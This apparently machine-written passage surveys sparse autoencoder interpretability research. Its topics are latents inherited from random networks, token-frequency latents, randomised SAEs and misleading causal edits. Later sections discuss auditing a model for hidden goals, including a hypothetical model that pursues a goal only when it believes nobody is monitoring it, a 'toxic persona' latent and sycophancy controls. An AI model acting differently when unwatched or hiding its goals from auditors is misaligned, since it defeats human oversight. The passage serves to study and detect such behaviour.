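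A little algebra explains how a random network can pass on structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of feature directions plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds the strengths of the features. If the layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from the columns of $D$ to the columns of $WD$ but leaves the sparse strengths unchanged, so an SAE can look for the same features afterward. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks add structure. When they fed Gaussian noise into a small random network, its outputs had sparser codes than they expected from unstructured data. Some latents may therefore come from the architecture rather than from the text or anything the model learned. They leave open which source matters more in Pythia.

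### Where trained models differ

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the variety of tokens on which latents fire. They took each latent's strongest examples, calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$, and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

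For example, one latent from a randomised Pythia-6.9B fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", while a latent from the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies. The automated description of the "Stark" latent was about people or entities with authority over something, which shows how loose such descriptions can be.

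Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, because the latents in the noise control had high entropy but no discernible meaning. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and accurate descriptions. Inheritance is therefore a good explanation for many single-token latents but a poor one for a latent that fires on many different words for the same idea.

These results cover one family of models and one corpus. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks. Repeatability distinguishes trained models from random ones better than description scores do, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights.

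### How much of a dictionary is about single tokens?

Single-token latents are common in dictionaries for trained models too. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran individual tokens through GPT-2 small and recorded which latents of a public SAE fired. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

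They blame an imbalance in the SAE's training text. In OpenWebText, some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. GPT-2's activations also depend mostly on the last few tokens, and the last three are generally enough to approximate the activations. An SAE can therefore remove much of its average error by memorising frequent short sequences.

Their remedy is to give the SAE a table with one vector for each token $t$ and add that vector to the reconstruction:

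$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The latents then only have to represent what the context adds. With the table, SAEs reached the same reconstruction error with about 25 per cent fewer active latents, and under 5 per cent of the latents fired on any single token. In a blind comparison, the average complexity of TopK latents rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). That comparison used only 20 latents from each SAE, so the result is preliminary.

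Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that token latents reflect the statistics of the text more than any interesting behaviour of the model. These latents do seem to tell a researcher very little, but they still describe the model accurately, because GPT-2's activations contain the current token and later layers can use it. A token latent is probably in the dictionary because its token is frequent, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a random network would have learned a similar one.

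### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. If high scores show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, an SAE that cannot learn them should score badly. They trained three restricted versions on OpenWebText:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values
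- a frozen encoder, in which random vectors determine what each latent responds to

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent; guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latent scores for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

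| Version | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated descriptions of the soft-frozen latents had an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained latents. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

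The scores are close, but full training has an advantage. Across two models, three layers and several designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing. No single restricted version came close on all three measures. Of these versions, the frozen decoder did best at concept detection and the soft-frozen decoder did best at editing.

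The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of exactly 0.8 to its starting value $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can therefore give the latent a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues show that a random starting direction has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of a given feature, which is true, but a latent can carry a good deal of information about a feature from further away. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a component of only 0.31, explained variance fell to 69 per cent and editing to 0.681. These are still respectable scores, so the objection weakens their conclusion without overturning it.

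They also noticed that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved from where they started. The figure at the end of training was 0.86. A latent's direction can therefore depend partly on the SAE's random starting weights, as well as on the model and the text.

### Three views of what a dictionary is

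Paulo and Belrose think researchers should choose a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space and not expect a universal list of features, because the space can be divided into categories in many ways and each category can be divided further. Their evidence is that different seeds produce different latents, many of them easy to interpret. Nelson and colleagues argue that if separate runs produce different features, then identifying a true set of features must be going badly too.

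That argument can fail when a dictionary is narrow. Two runs could by chance each find a different part of the true list of features, and their latents would then differ even though all of them were real.

Peng and colleagues take roughly this position. In their atomic theory, a dictionary is a partial list of real features, beginning with the most common, plus some mixtures that should separate as the dictionary grows. Paulo and Belrose report the opposite trend, that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale. The two findings are easier to reconcile using counts of latents instead of percentages. In the seed test by Peng and colleagues, a smaller share of latents matched at a width of 32,768 than at 4,096, but the number of matches rose from about 3,600 to about 17,900, while the number of unmatched latents grew faster.

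However, the latents found on two corpora could overlap even if the model had learned nothing. Two corpora in the same language have the same common words, and a random network's activations still encode which word it was given. A random network could also satisfy the theory's main assumption, that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Peng and colleagues' comparison with principal components leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot test whether the shared latents were learned. Repeating the comparison on an embedding model with random weights would test this.

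O'Neill and colleagues treat a dictionary as a tool fitted to a domain, such as medicine. This makes selection an advantage but does not resolve shaping or inheritance. A narrow corpus may contain few examples in which related concepts occur separately, and its stock phrases would pass through a random network like any other phrases. As future work, O'Neill and colleagues suggest building causal circuits from domain latents, which would test whether the model uses those latents.

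These views differ less on existing dictionaries than on what more width and better training would achieve. There is decent support for the idea that the frequent, repeatable latents reflect real underlying features, but it is safer to describe the rest of a dictionary as a "useful decomposition". Under either view, a researcher can't assume that a particular latent is one of the model's own units.

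### Do causal effects settle the matter?

One argument that latents describe the model, and not just the text, is that researchers can change a latent and observe a change in the model's output. For example, adding a latent's direction might make the model produce Latin text.

Such an experiment does establish that the model responds to the direction. But a model responds to a great many directions. If the output depends on the activation approximately through a matrix $J$, adding $\alpha d$ changes the output by $\alpha J d$, which is zero only for directions the later layers ignore. Suppose Latin and law have perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$, and a dictionary has merged them into $d = (g_1 + g_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Adding $d$ has the effect

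$$\alpha J d = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}\,(J g_1 + J g_2)$$

The model would produce more Latin and more legal text, as expected from a latent for Latin maxims. The experiment would succeed even though the model has separate features for Latin and law.

Interventions can also work through a route the model never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Let $c$ be a direction that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output. Let $s$ be a perpendicular direction that strongly affects the output but is always inactive on ordinary text. A researcher tests the direction $d = (c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ by replacing one input's component along $d$ with another's. If the concept has strength 0 in the original input $x$ and 1 in the other, the edited activation is

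$$x + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,d = x + \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

The edit switches on $s$, so the output changes along with the concept. The researcher would conclude that the model uses $d$ to act on the concept, but in normal operation $c$ affects nothing and $s$ is never active.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in experiments to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The counterexample therefore proves that a successful edit can mislead, but not that most successful edits do.

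The results for frozen SAEs are more worrying, because they come from an ordinary benchmark. The soft-frozen decoder, whose directions had to stay near random starting points, matched the fully trained one at causal editing on layer 12. The editing test trains a mask to choose which latents to swap. With tens of thousands to choose from, a group of latents can produce a precise edit even if none of them is a unit of the model.

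*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, separates the two questions in a similar way. Its measure of where causal effects occur was stable across networks trained from different seeds, even where SAEs with different seeds had learned different directions. This suggests that a finding about causes can be reliable even when the set of learned features varies.

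Removing a latent may have no effect even if the model uses the feature, because another pathway may do the same job, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. A successful intervention doesn't show that the latent is a unit, either. Causal tests are still the best evidence against pure inheritance, especially when the goal is control. Someone who only wants to stop a model from behaving badly may not care whether the direction is a unit, as long as the intervention works on the relevant text.

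### Does a missing latent mean a missing goal?

Using a dictionary to support claims about a model's goals relies on it more heavily than most other uses do. An auditor might search the latents for signs of deception or a hidden objective, find none, and feel reassured. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find such a goal if the model had one.

Let $\pi$ be the probability of the goal before the search, and $q$ the probability that the search would find a latent for it if the model had it. Assuming no false alarms, the probability of the goal after an unsuccessful search is

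$$\frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. With $q = 0.05$, it falls only to 19 per cent, so the auditor has learned almost nothing from the search.

$q$ is likely to be low when the training corpus rarely evokes the goal. Suppose a model pursues a goal only when it concludes that nobody is monitoring it, and ordinary web text leads it to that conclusion once in 10 million tokens. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a dictionary would need roughly 10 million live latents for an even chance of including the relevant feature. Most public dictionaries are far smaller. If the goal never affects the model's activations on the corpus, no dictionary width would be enough.

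Even if a latent for the goal exists, the auditor has to run text that makes it fire and then recognise the latent. If each of the three steps (getting a latent, making it fire, recognising it) has a 50 per cent chance of success, $q$ is about 0.13. A more specific latent may also have absorbed the general one, or the goal may be spread over many latents. A goal may even have no direction of its own and be only a pattern in how the model acts across many situations, in which case a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it.

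An auditor can raise $q$ by training the autoencoder on text that resembles the situations of concern, such as long transcripts of agents working unsupervised. They can estimate $q$ by fine-tuning copies of the model to have known objectives and checking how often the same procedure finds them. If it usually does, a negative result is much more informative, though planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arose by themselves.

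### What does a latent that is present show?

Conversely, finding a latent for a concept does not show that the model has a corresponding goal. A latent for deception, for example, will fire on spy novels. The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o is better evidence about the model than most, because Wang and colleagues found the same kind of character in the pretraining documents and chat logs that activated it most strongly, and in the model's output when they strengthened it.

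That is good evidence that the direction represents a kind of character and influences how the model behaves. It does not show that the model has a lasting goal of causing harm, that "toxic persona" is a single unit in the model, or which documents taught GPT-4o the association. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* addresses the last question by identifying documents in a pretraining corpus that activate such features and testing whether naturally occurring documents like these can induce misalignment. Most earlier experiments used synthetic data.

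Reading the latent on two corpora was an important precaution. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed why, using BERT, an early language model from Google. When the researchers read the sentences from one corpus that most activated a single neuron, the neuron seemed to have a simple meaning, but it seemed to have a different simple meaning on each of two other corpora. Random directions in the model's activations produced the same illusion.

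Part of the explanation is that any one corpus contains only a narrow range of possible sentences. The sentences that activate a direction most strongly are only the strongest in that corpus. If a direction responds to several things and the corpus contains only one of them, the examples will all be alike and the label will look certain. The geometry of BERT's activations also contributed.

SAE latents should be less prone to this than neurons because each fires on few tokens, but they are not immune. Someone who saw the "transform" latent fire only on mathematics would label it "mathematical transforms", and someone who saw it fire only on film reviews would label it "robots". An auditor would most likely make this error by labelling a latent using web text and then relying on the label in conversations. For example, a latent labelled "concealing information" based on crime fiction might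 fire in a chat because the model is correctly keeping a password private.

### Four controls

Suppose an auditor finds a latent that fires when a chat model praises a weak argument, and proposes that the model has the goal of pleasing its users. Four controls address different ways in which this could be wrong:

| Control | Result that would count against the proposal |
|---|---|
| Train on a second corpus | The latent disappears or divides, although the corpus contains plenty of flattery |
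| Train with a second seed | No similar latent appears on the same corpus |
| Train on a randomised model | A latent appears that fires on the same tokens |
| Intervene on new text | The model flatters no less when the latent is suppressed, or changes in unrelated ways |

The second corpus should contain the parts of the proposed concept separately, for example sincere praise of good arguments and polite criticism of bad ones. If the latent responds to all praise, the proposal about pleasing users loses most of its support. A corpus with hardly any flattery would be a poor choice, because the latent would probably disappear even if it were a real feature.

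The second seed supplies the baseline for judging the change of corpus, and several seeds are better than one.

The auditor has to match latents with those from the randomised model by when they fire, because the directions in two unrelated networks are not comparable. A match would suggest that the latent follows particular words, such as "brilliant" or "great question". The trained model might still use those words for some purpose, so a match weakens the evidence for a learned concept of flattery but does not rule it out. This control is mainly useful for latents that fire on a narrow range of tokens.

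The causal test should change the latent's score and leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the original scores are $f$ and the edited ones $f'$, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing the activation to

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f)$$

Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of the SAE's errors. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest comparing the edit with others of the same size, using scores that occur naturally, and measuring effects on behaviour that should not change. For this proposal, the new text should include situations where pleasing the user conflicts with something else the model usually does, such as correcting a factual error. If suppressing the latent makes the model correct users more often, and random edits of the same size do not, the latent influences how the model trades off pleasing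 users against correcting them. Calling pleasing users a goal would still require evidence that the model pursues it by different means in different situations.
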